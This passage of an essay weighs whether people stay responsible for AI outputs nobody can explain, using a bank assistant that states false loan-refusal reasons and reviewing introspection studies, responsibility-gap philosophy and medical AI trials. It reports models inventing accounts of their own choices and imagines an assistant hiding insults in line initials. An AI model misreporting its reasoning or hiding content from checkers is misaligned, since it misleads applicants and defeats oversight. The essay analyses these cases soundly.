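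Another of Lindsey's experiments comes close to the officer's question. Lindsey asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident. But if Lindsey had added the numbers for "bread" to its earlier activity, the model more often replied that it had meant the word, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. So the reply about whether it had meant the word depended on the network's earlier activity and wasn't only a guess from the text. The writing assistant might likewise be right that it had been heading for "address" and wrong about why.

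Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show self-monitoring. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection into the model's internal activity, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when the instructions explained the difference. This suggests that the models detected something unusual but not where it came from. The researchers had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar limit in large open models, which could often tell that something was odd but guessed common words such as "apple" when asked what it was.

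An experiment with more encouraging results for a bank comes from Plunkett and colleagues. As Lindsey recounts, in 2025 they trained two versions of GPT-4o to make choices using random weights for each option's attributes, and the models could then report those weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Singh and colleagues note that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it. A bank might not care about that distinction as long as the weights were right. But the researchers could check the weights because they had chosen them, and nobody has a list of weights for checking the writing assistant's account.

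### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson drew attention to experiments in which people confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). In one, shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. A loan officer who refuses an applicant on instinct and then cites the applicant's debts may be making the same mistake.

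Machines are therefore not alone in making up reasons, but that does not justify relying on a machine's account. If the officer's and the assistant's accounts are both unreliable, the bank should check both. The assistant is much easier to check because the bank can delete one line of the application and generate a thousand new drafts, but it cannot have the officer make the original decision again without that line.

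An officer's stated reason can also be useful when it doesn't accurately describe what led to the decision. An officer who has told one applicant that debts were the problem will find it awkward to refuse the next applicant, who has no debts, without giving a different reason. The assistant's explanation doesn't constrain the next letter this way, because the assistant usually writes each letter from a fresh prompt.

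### Using the assistant's reply

The assistant's reply about "address" is weak evidence, and it is weaker still if the officer asks in a new conversation. In the original conversation, the model can draw on the prompt and on its calculations for the earlier text. If the officer pastes the letter into a new one, the model has only the letter and can do little more than guess, as any other reader would.

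Suppose the assistant replies that the bank's instruction to "always state a reason" led it to pick the address history. The bank can test this by removing the instruction and the address history one at a time and counting the false reasons again after each change. If neither change makes a difference, the reply was probably wrong. If one does, the new count is the evidence, and the reply was useful because it suggested what to test. Asking the assistant again can't replace this test, because a model can repeat the same false account every time, as Pratama and Tseng's did.

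The bank can't give the applicant the assistant's reply as the reason for the refusal, and this would be true even if the assistant were better at introspection. The assistant had no part in calculating the score, so even a perfectly faithful reply would explain only how a word got into the letter. The bank has to get the reason from the scoring model. All it can properly tell the applicant about the address is that the letter was wrong.

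If a language model makes the credit decision itself, as in the experiments by AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, its explanation is at least about that decision. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that such explanations would help applicants on average, but about 7% of the explanations from leading models in their study misled all five predictors. An applicant given a misleading explanation might pay off the debts it mentioned and still not get the loan.

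## Whether unexplained outputs leave nobody responsible

The bank can find out that its letter is false without finding out why the model wrote it. Who is responsible for the letter depends partly on what "responsible" means. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed four senses of the word in 1968, but according to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, debates about AI rarely reflect them. Five senses matter for the letter:

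| Sense | Question | The false letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal responsibility | Who or what brought it about? | The language model, the bank's instructions and the officer who sent it |
| Role responsibility | Whose job was it to get this right? | The officer's for the letter, a manager's for the assistant |
| Blame | Who did wrong without an excuse? | Depends on what each person knew and could have done |
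| Answerability | Whom may the applicant rightly ask to account for their part? | The bank, at least |
| Liability | Who has a legal duty to pay or accept a sanction? | Depends on the law |

If a driver crashes because the brakes failed the day after a proper service, the driver caused the crash but isn't to blame for it. The driver's insurer may have to pay even though it didn't cause the crash. So "nobody is responsible" can be true if it means that nobody is to blame, but false if it means that nobody caused the harm or has to pay for it.

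Most of the debate is about blame, which is usually said to have two conditions. Under the control condition, a person is to blame for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it. Under the knowledge condition, they are to blame only if they knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. For example, an officer who sends a letter unread doesn't know that it is false, but that is no excuse if reading it was the officer's job.

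### The argument for a responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody is responsible comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, which starts with ordinary products. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave and the user was in control of this one. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. With more complicated machines, the operating manual explains what to expect, which transfers control, and therefore responsibility, to the operator.

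No manual can say exactly what a learning machine will do. In numbered steps, Matthias's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't predict what it will do in a particular case, so they don't have enough control over it.
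3. It is therefore unjust to hold them responsible for what it does in that case.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. Some of the resulting harms call for someone to be responsible.
6. So there are harms for which someone should be responsible and nobody is.

Matthias leaves the fourth step mostly unstated. He also thinks society won't avoid the problem by giving up learning machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

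Matthias supports the second step by arguing that programmers lose control gradually. He says those who train a neural network can't read what it has learned or see what it has failed to learn. Some machines also keep learning by trial and error after they enter service, so mistakes are a normal part of how they improve.

### Matthias's four cases

The first case is a vehicle on Mars. In one version, a technician steers it from Earth during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. In the other version, the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, notes how hard each stretch was to cross, and avoids ground that looks like the hard stretches. It also falls into a hole, and the programmer can say that the method was sensible and correctly implemented.

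If that is true, the second loss is much like the first, an accident on a risky mission that everyone had accepted. But if the team knew that holes on Mars often look like flat ground, it chose a bad method and can be blamed. The vehicle's ability to learn doesn't determine whether the team is to blame.

In the second case, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great expense. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted where the lift would be that morning, but it could presumably have added a rule that no call waits longer than five minutes, whatever the lift has learned. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point", a distinction the executive would probably reject.

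The third case is a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, for use where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 50 of them have cancer. A cautious setting might miss one cancer and give 190 healthy people a false alarm, while a relaxed setting might miss ten cancers and give 20 healthy people a false alarm. Designers who choose the cautious setting can't predict which healthy people will get false alarms, but they know there will be about 190.

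Matthias concludes that the programmer can't justly be held responsible for a false alarm if the program's limits are known beforehand. That may be right about blame, but if so, it is because the programmer made a defensible choice, not because they lacked control. Someone with a good justification can still be asked to give it, and a patient who spent weeks afraid because of a false alarm might reasonably want to hear it.

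The robot pet is the most difficult case. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's AIBO, a toy dog, that can change the way it walks. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, runs into a small child and injures him. The parents had perhaps only seen it walk, so they have a good excuse. The manufacturer has a weaker one. It may not have thought of galloping, but it built a machine that was free to change its gait in homes with children, and it could have limited the machine's speed.

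In three of the four cases, then, somebody could have limited the harm without predicting the particular event. The Mars vehicle might be an exception, but it is doubtful that anyone needs to be responsible in that case.

### Unpredictable outputs and unexplained ones

Matthias argues mainly from the fact that nobody can predict what learning machines will do, but an output can be predictable and still unexplained. Nobody can follow how Pratama and Tseng's most accurate credit model reaches a score, yet a bank can run it on any application and see the score before deciding anything. Conversely, nobody can predict a lottery draw, even though people understand how the balls come out.

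The officer couldn't have predicted that the draft would mention addresses, but the draft was on the screen before it could do any harm, and the officer chose to send it. Matthias's lift and robot pet act before anyone can check what they are about to do. His second premise therefore fits an AI agent that sends letters on its own much better than an assistant whose drafts somebody reads. It also fits machines that keep learning in use better than the bank's language model, whose parameters stay the same unless the outside company changes them.

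Being unable to explain an output afterwards doesn't by itself excuse anyone, because the control and knowledge conditions concern what people could do and know before the harm occurred. If the bank should have been checking its letters in March, its inability to explain one of them in June doesn't change that.

Opacity can matter earlier, though, because engineers who can't read a network can't rule out errors by inspecting it. They depend on tests and may miss a fault that no test covers. They may then not have known about the fault, and anyone who claims they should have known has to argue for it.

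Opacity also makes it harder to find out who was at fault. The false reasons could come from the outside company's training, from the bank's instructions or from both. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, the difficulty of identifying who is to blame and a misalignment of control. Failure to explain an output mainly causes the first problem, in which somebody may well be to blame even though it is hard to tell who.

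### Foreseeing the kind of error

A person can foresee a kind of error without foreseeing any single instance of it, and this is the main objection to Matthias's second premise. At a temperature of 0.5, about 105 of every 1,000 of the bank's drafts blamed the applicant's address. If the drafts are independent, the probability that a batch of 50 contains at least one such letter is

$$1 - (1 - 0.105)^{50} \approx 0.996$$

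The bank can't predict which of the 50 applicants will receive it, but can be almost certain that at least one will. A manager who knows this and does nothing is careless towards all of them.

Whether the manager is negligent depends on what a precaution would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose a false reason costs an applicant £50 on average in wasted time and effort. The expected harm is 0.105 × £50, or £5.25 per letter. If the bank could catch nearly all of these errors by spending £1 per letter on checks, failing to do so would be hard to defend. The bank can make this calculation without an explanation of the network.

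In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, published on the Blog of the APA, the consultant Alexandra Frye applies the same reasoning to companies. Companies already know that chatbots confidently invent facts, that systems do worse on cases unlike their training data, and that nobody can reliably explain a particular decision by a black box model. Frye concludes that a company can't defend itself by saying it can't explain an output, because it knew about that limitation when it deployed the system.

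Matthias anticipated part of this objection. In another footnote, he admits that lift makers can make statistical predictions, for example that 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance. But he says this is no guarantee against errors and "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". Such figures don't help predict one bad wait, but somebody deciding whether to install the lift, or whether it needs a limit on waiting times, has to rely on them.

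A weakness of the objection is that whether the error was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. Nobody could have foreseen that the assistant would tell this particular applicant that their address was the reason. It was foreseeable that the assistant would cause some sort of harm, but that description is too vague to guard against. A fair description has to be specific enough to suggest a precaution. "The assistant will give reasons that played no part in the score" meets that standard, since the bank could compare each stated reason with the scorecard.

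Some errors won't meet it. If the assistant began to hide insults in the first letters of each line, the bank could fairly say that nobody had thought to look for that. Frye argues that even then the company has duties to respond quickly, tell people what happened, compensate them and fix the cause. The bank can use that excuse only once, because after the first incident it knows about the problem.

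People also disagree about who decides what counts as enough care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compared AI with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame, and people accept this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. On this view, AI systems should have the lowest tolerance for failure that is technically feasible, and accidents within that tolerance needn't be anyone's fault.

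Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers have agreed on standards for bridges, but it is unclear whether anyone can set comparable ones for systems that behave unexpectedly and have many contributors. This is a fair criticism of the general proposal, but it has less force for the letter, because a bank can count how many of its letters give false reasons.

### Whether a gap would matter

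Suppose everyone took reasonable care and a harmful letter went out anyway. In 2022 the philosopher Peter Königs argued that such cases may exist but that "we need not be too concerned about them". According to *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (Champagne, 2025), Königs holds that a maker or operator who was negligent, reckless or malicious is to blame, however autonomous the system is. On this view, responsibility gaps can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and they don't remove the incentive to be careful, because careless people can still be blamed.

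Champagne objects that nobody can consistently believe in responsibility gaps and be indifferent to them. A hurricane far out at sea may trouble no one, but then it isn't a calamity, because the word "calamity" implies suffering and loss. Likewise, "responsibility gap" implies that responsibility is missing where there ought to be some, so anyone who admits that gaps exist admits that there is a problem.

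Königs had foreseen this reply, and wrote that if the word "gap" implies a problem, then responsibility gaps "do not exist at all". Champagne welcomes this as a more consistent position. But Königs's answer also shows that the argument about definitions settles little, because the two could agree about every real case and differ only over what to call it.

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility can be assigned to people in a case under accepted theories and how much people strongly intuit that somebody should bear. A storm that destroys a house leaves no gap, because nobody thinks anyone ought to be morally responsible for a storm. Da Silva also reports Johannes Himmelreich's stricter conditions, under which a gap arises when something with a minimal capacity to act does a thing, nobody is responsible for it, and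 a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

The letter might meet the first condition if acting is defined broadly. It meets the third, since an officer who typed a false reason would be responsible. It does not meet the second if somebody at the bank could have read or checked it.

Champagne also objects to Königs's call for engineers to do more to foresee and limit harm. By definition, Champagne says, nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous agent does, any more than parents can with their adult children. If a manufacturer had some input into a robot's particular action, the robot wasn't truly autonomous. Champagne's example is a revolver from the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who choose their own direction. If a police officer fired it and a bullet went after a bystander, it would seem wrong to blame the officer.

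It seems right, however, to blame whoever issued such a revolver to the police. Champagne partly agrees, and suggests that people could refrain from releasing autonomous robots or demand that those who release them answer for the results. His argument therefore shows that people can lose control of a robot once they release it, but can still be blamed for deciding to release it. He also says that robots able to make their own decisions in his strict sense don't exist yet. The bank's writing assistant isn't one, because changing its instructions or temperature setting changes the letters.

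### Answering without being at fault

Königs and Champagne both treat responsibility mainly as blame. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, starts from answerability instead and concludes that too many people are responsible when AI causes harm, which is nearly the opposite of Matthias's conclusion.

Kiener's central example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who is driving carefully runs over a child in an accident he couldn't have foreseen or avoided. He isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can rightly ask him to explain what happened from his side, and he owes them a reply, even if he can only say that he did his best and it wasn't enough.

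Kiener generalises from the driver to a sufficient condition. A person is answerable for a harm if two clauses are true of them:

- They caused the harm or contributed to it.
- They already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

Neither clause mentions fault. Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something doesn't disappear when a person fails to do it. A parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today, even for a good reason, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver had reason to keep pedestrians safe, and once that is no longer possible, the next best thing is to answer to the family. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of the case, not as a proof. Many philosophers would reject it. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement,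 and so not for pure accidents.

If Kiener is right, Matthias's first premise is false for answerability, whatever its merits for blame. The two clauses can be tried on everyone who had a hand in the bank's letter:

| Party | Contributed to the false letter? | Had a duty to guard against false reasons? | Meets Kiener's condition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The analysts who built the scoring model | Yes, since without the refusal there would have been no letter | No, their duty was to guard against bad scores | No |
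| The outside company | Yes, it trained the language model | Yes, in general terms, since invented statements are a known risk | Yes |
| The bank's managers | Yes, they wrote the instructions and added no check | Yes | Yes |
| The loan officer | Yes, by sending it | Yes | Yes |
| The applicant | Yes, by supplying an address history | No | No |

The first clause excludes almost nobody, not even people who once posted letters about addresses on the web, if the model learned from those letters. The second clause accounts for nearly all the exclusions, so the result depends heavily on how broadly one defines people's duties. Kiener defines them broadly, assuming that everyone involved in developing and using an AI system has to guard against the risks normally associated with it. A narrower definition might excuse the outside company, which has never heard of this applicant and may have warned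 the bank to check its facts.

One might expect the first clause to fail when nobody can explain the output, because then nobody can say who contributed. But the bank can test for contributions from outside the network. Suppose that it suspects its own instruction to "always state a reason" and also the way the outside company trained the model. It can remove the instruction, try another company's model, do both, and count the false reasons in 1,000 drafts each time. With invented figures, two possible patterns are:

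| Setup | False reasons if both causes were needed | False reasons if either was enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 105 | 105 |
| Instruction removed | 2 | 105 |
| Other model | 2 | 105 |
| Both changed | 2 | 2 |

Kiener illustrates both patterns with a self-driving car crash. In one version, an engineer's software speeds up when it mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the owner has fitted tyres with poor grip. Neither would have caused the crash alone. In the other, the engineer's software and the owner's settings would each have been enough to cause it. Kiener holds that both people are answerable either way, and that sharing responsibility with more people doesn't reduce anyone's share. At most, a larger contribution gives someone a stronger duty to answer and makes it reasonable to approach them first.

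Kiener argues that when many people are answerable, it would be impractical to make all of them answer, and arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. This is a serious problem for a crash involving hundreds of engineers, testers and regulators. The bank's case is easier because the bank chose to use the assistant, has the records, and is the only party the applicant dealt with. Asking the bank first is therefore not arbitrary, and the bank can then take up the matter with its supplier.

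Kiener also distinguishes answering for an outcome from explaining its causes. A witness can explain an accident, but the driver has to account for his own conduct. The bank can therefore answer for the letter without knowing why the network produced "address". It can say why it used the assistant, what checks it had, and that the stated reason was false. It is harder for the bank to answer if the applicant asks why it refused the loan. An honest account of that decision has to include its grounds, and if the scoring model is unreadable, the bank may have only rough estimates of them.

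Some will object that an applicant who lost a house because of the bank's mistake wants more than a polite explanation of its procedures. Da Silva makes the related point that an explanation doesn't obviously fill a gap in culpability if people need redress. Kiener replies that a fair system of answering would leave little need for blame, and that people can still be blamed if the answers reveal a fault. That is persuasive about blame, but compensation is a question of liability, and the bank could owe the applicant money even if nobody had done anything wrong.

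### Which gaps opacity widens

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that both Matthias and his critics have oversimplified the problem, and they divide it into four gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Effect of opacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | Some, mainly by making errors harder to foresee and trace |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to each other | Large and direct |
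| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to the public | Large, but secrecy and outsourcing can have the same effect |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duties to prevent harm, and their ability and will to fulfil them | Small and indirect |

Opacity is only one source of the culpability gap, and organisations could produce such gaps long before machine learning. Da Silva describes a committee of three employees who must decide whether to accept a pay cut to fund safety measures. The cut goes ahead only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. Each member says no to a different question, so every question passes by two votes to one and the cut goes through, although all three members oppose it. An employee who feels wronged by the cut can't easily say which member to blame.

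Complicated AI projects have the same structure but involve more people. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap attributed to AI is always reducible either to this problem of "many hands" or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups. A bank could reduce the many-hands problem by naming one manager to decide whether the assistant is fit for use. This would work just as well if nobody ever learned how the network produces its outputs.

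Opacity most clearly affects moral accountability, the ordinary practice of asking people why they did something and getting a reason. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system and can't tell the patient what the diagnosis is based on. This weakens accountability even if the doctor has done nothing wrong and the diagnosis is correct. The loan officer is in the same position when an applicant asks about a score of 0.41.

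The paper mentions two other kinds of black box in public bodies besides the technical one. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion moves from case workers to programmers and data analysts, whom citizens can't meet. If the agency buys from a private company, that company may also refuse to reveal how the software works. Even a readable scorecard wouldn't help citizens if the agency's contract kept it secret.

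Active responsibility is the responsibility to prevent future harm. A manager at a technology company might sincerely believe that the product benefits the public and that any bad effects on users are somebody else's concern. In this example, the manager's education and the company's culture produce that attitude. Better explanations of the product's outputs would probably not change it, although it is convenient for such a manager to believe that nobody understands these systems.

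Da Silva doubts that all four gaps belong under one name, because they have different causes and need different remedies. Making AI more explainable could improve public accountability without changing the culpability gap. The division still helps in assessing the claim that unexplained outputs leave nobody responsible. That claim is usually about blame, but opacity is only one of several causes of the culpability gap, and it does more damage to people's ability to give each other reasons.

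### What changes when the output is text

Earlier analytic systems raised questions of responsibility in fairly well-defined tasks, such as diagnosis or driving. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) points out that generative AI raises these questions in everyday work, because people use it to draft messages, plan and get advice. Users may also defer to its judgement because its output sounds human.

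A chatbot's human tone can also make a responsibility gap seem larger than it is. In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026) argue that people who ask chatbots for personal advice enter a relationship with an adviser for whom no human is straightforwardly responsible. No human listened and chose the words, as a counsellor would. But a company decided to offer the service, knew that people would ask it about their health and marriages, and could test the advice it gave. The company may therefore be responsible, even though users won't find anyone responsible within the conversation itself.

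Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that a person normally has to contribute effort, skill or sacrifice to deserve credit for a good result. To deserve blame for a bad one, it is enough to have been reckless or negligent, which takes no effort. A student who hands in an essay that a chatbot wrote in ten seconds deserves little credit if it is excellent, but can deserve full blame if it libels someone.

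The officer faces the same imbalance. Few people will give the officer credit for 1,000 clear and accurate letters written by the assistant, but "a machine wrote it" is a poor excuse for carelessly sending a false one. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this imbalance to produce "achievement gaps", as people supervise systems that do the work they once got recognition for.

Some of the same researchers tested whether the public agrees. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, surveyed 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Depending on the version, the writer of the post was Robin, a standard language model, or a model trained further on Robin's own writing. The post was either helpful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants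 rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

The table shows how much the ratings changed when Robin used a standard model instead of writing by hand. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the comparison there.

| Country | Credit for a helpful post | Blame for a harmful post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 (not significant) |
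| China | −11.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |

Participants in all three countries gave Robin less credit, but not significantly less blame, for a post written with a standard model than for one written by hand. When the model was trained on Robin's own writing, credit was not significantly lower than for a post written by hand. Participants may have been giving Robin credit for the earlier work that went into the model.

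The study measures what people think, and they could be wrong about what Robin deserves. Robin also skims the post in every version, so the study only tests careless users. A story about a user who checked every claim but missed one subtle error would better test whether blame stays the same. The theory implies that this user deserves less blame, because they weren't negligent. They might also deserve some credit, since checking a text properly takes skill and effort. The asymmetry is therefore greatest for people who generate text and barely look at it.

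Earp and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may also discourage people from using generative AI or admitting that they do. But Porsdam Mann and colleagues want users to disclose that use, partly because people who vet a text can take extra care only if they know where it came from.

### Signing text whose grounds nobody knows

Suppose the officer signs the letter about addresses, although nobody knows why the model wrote that sentence. People who sign a letter normally vouch for what it says, not for how it came to be written. They sign letters that colleagues drafted without knowing what the colleagues were thinking, and those letters still count as the signer's own.

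The officer therefore needed grounds for believing the sentence, but didn't need to know why the model generated it. Ten minutes spent checking the sentence against the application and the list of facts in the scoring model would have exposed the error.

The case is harder when the officer can't check a sentence. The assistant might write that the bank refused the loan because the applicant's income is too low for the amount requested. That is plausible, and income is among the facts the scoring model uses, but if the model is unreadable, the officer may be unable to confirm that income was the main reason. Even if the sentence is true, the officer would have told the applicant something without knowing whether it was true. Opacity doesn't excuse the officer, but it is a reason not to sign, or to write only what the bank can support, such as that the estimated risk was above its limit.

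A signature might also create responsibility that wasn't there before. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI by declaring that they are, either before or after the harm, much as they can permit something by consenting to it. He rejects an earlier proposal by Champagne and Tonkens, under which a military commander would agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Agreeing to answer for harm is more modest than volunteering to be punished, and easier to accept.

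If Kiener is right, a senior manager could write to the applicant and take responsibility for the false letter, even if nobody could show which of several people had caused it. The bank would not need to finish its investigation first, and the applicant would have someone to question.

The power is less convincing when an employer exercises it on someone else's behalf. Consent given under pressure usually doesn't count, and an officer who must sign 150 generated letters a day or lose the job has hardly volunteered to answer for them. The control condition supports the same conclusion. If the bank allows 30 seconds for each letter and doesn't let officers see which facts the score used, they have little control over whether the letters are true, and most of the blame belongs to whoever set those terms.

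## Whether people can oversee outputs they cannot explain

A bank that refused to use any output it couldn't explain would have to give up its writing assistant and probably its most accurate credit model. Some philosophers think that would be a mistake, because people can test how often a system is right without knowing how it works. Lawmakers and companies often count on a human reviewer to catch the remaining errors. Researchers have studied both testing and human review, mostly in medicine.

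### Reliability in place of explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. They used these drugs because patients got better. Plausible theories have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't.

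The philosopher Alex London applied this line of thought to AI in 2019. According to *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023), London pointed out that doctors' overall impressions of a patient are often neither transparent nor well documented, and that nobody fully understands how some common medicines work. Anyone who accepts these impressions and medicines needs a reason beyond opacity to reject a black box that has done equally well in tests.

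Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this view called computational reliabilism. They argue that people are justified in believing a system's result if the process behind it usually gives correct ones, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Evidence that the process is reliable can come from comparisons with known answers, checks that results don't depend on a quirk of the model, the system's record in use, and expert judgement.

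Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation software doesn't solve the problem, because it is another algorithm that people have to take on trust. This criticism is fair when applied to an untested heat map. But researchers can test some explanations by intervening in the network, as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced "Texas" features with "California" ones. A scorecard also avoids the problem, because people don't need a second algorithm to explain it.

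A bigger difficulty is that a system is reliable only for some range of cases. The philosopher Dina Babushkina imagines someone who will adopt an animal if an image classifier identifies it as a dog and not a wolf. The classifier has a high success rate, but all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it learned to identify wolves by the snow. The success rate is accurate for similar pictures but nearly worthless for predicting how the classifier will label a wolf on grass. Testing it on pictures with other backgrounds would expose the fault, but someone has to think of doing that, and an explanation of the classifier's outputs might suggest it.

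A neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated people with asthma as safer than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction was accurate as long as hospitals kept doing this, but using it to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous. Defenders of reliability can say that nobody had tested the network for that decision. The researchers who reported the problem preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the effect of asthma.

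Even a reliable result doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that warns of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Of two doctors who both put safety first, one might give antibiotics at once, while the other might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

Lang and colleagues describe a harder case. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record says that it is benign. The radiologist defers to the system and doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. Suppose that half of such tumours are malignant, that the AI is right 95% of the time and the radiologist 90%, and that their errors are independent. The probability of cancer when they disagree in this way is

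$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.05}{0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

The AI is still more likely to be right, so the radiologist has good reason to believe it. But a 32% chance of cancer is a strong reason to do a biopsy. With these figures, the mistake was to let the more reliable opinion settle whether to do one.

### What a trial of 106,000 women can show

The best evidence for relying on an unexplained system comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each set of images. In AI-supported screening, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each set, and helped them spot possible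 cancers.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the detection rates from an earlier report on the same trial:

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The last row is the first row divided by the sum of the first two, apart from rounding. AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. No one had to explain the software's individual judgements to establish these results.

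The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% comes mostly from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening. The number found between screenings fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been dangerous ones caught early, and others might never have caused harm. The trial can't show how many were of each kind, because it didn't measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses. It also tested radiologists working with one AI system in one country's programme, so it isn't evidence that the software could work alone.

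A trial like this provides a patient with information only about people like her. With AI, about 21 of every 1,000 women would be told they might have cancer, and six of those 21 would have it. A woman with this result therefore has a roughly 30% chance of cancer, but the trial can't show whether she is one of the six or what the software detected in her images.

Averages for narrower groups of patients help up to a point. For women with extremely dense breasts, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening found 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without. But screening found only about 340 cancers in the whole AI group, so dividing the women further by age and family history would soon leave too few cancers for a reliable estimate. Another test, such as a biopsy, would help the patient more than a narrower average or an explanation of the network would.

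Systems that write open-ended text are rarely tested in trials of this kind. Screening is one task, and it usually becomes clear later who had cancer, whereas a writing assistant does many tasks, the letters it writes can be wrong in many ways, and its supplier may replace the model before a trial is over. The trials of language models in diagnosis are smaller, and their results are mixed. In one that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a later trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone.

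Sánchez suggests that the difference comes from how much work checking takes. A radiologist can quickly look again at a spot the software has marked, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The bank could test its assistant on refusal letters alone. If staff checked 300 letters and found no false reasons, the true rate of letters with false reasons could still be as high as about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce a clean sample about one time in 20 ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). If the bank sends 1,000 letters a week, ten of them could give false reasons. The bank would have to repeat the test whenever the outside company changed the model or a manager rewrote the instructions.

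### The charge of a double standard

People can't fully explain their own decisions either. In 2019 Zerilli and colleagues objected to holding AI to a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers. According to Durán and Jongsma, Zerilli and colleagues also rejected the assumption that anyone can effectively inspect how a person reached a decision. Nisbett and Wilson's study supports this, since shoppers in it gave confident but wrong reasons for choosing a pair of stockings. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, even though many of them couldn't explain in detail how the scanners work.

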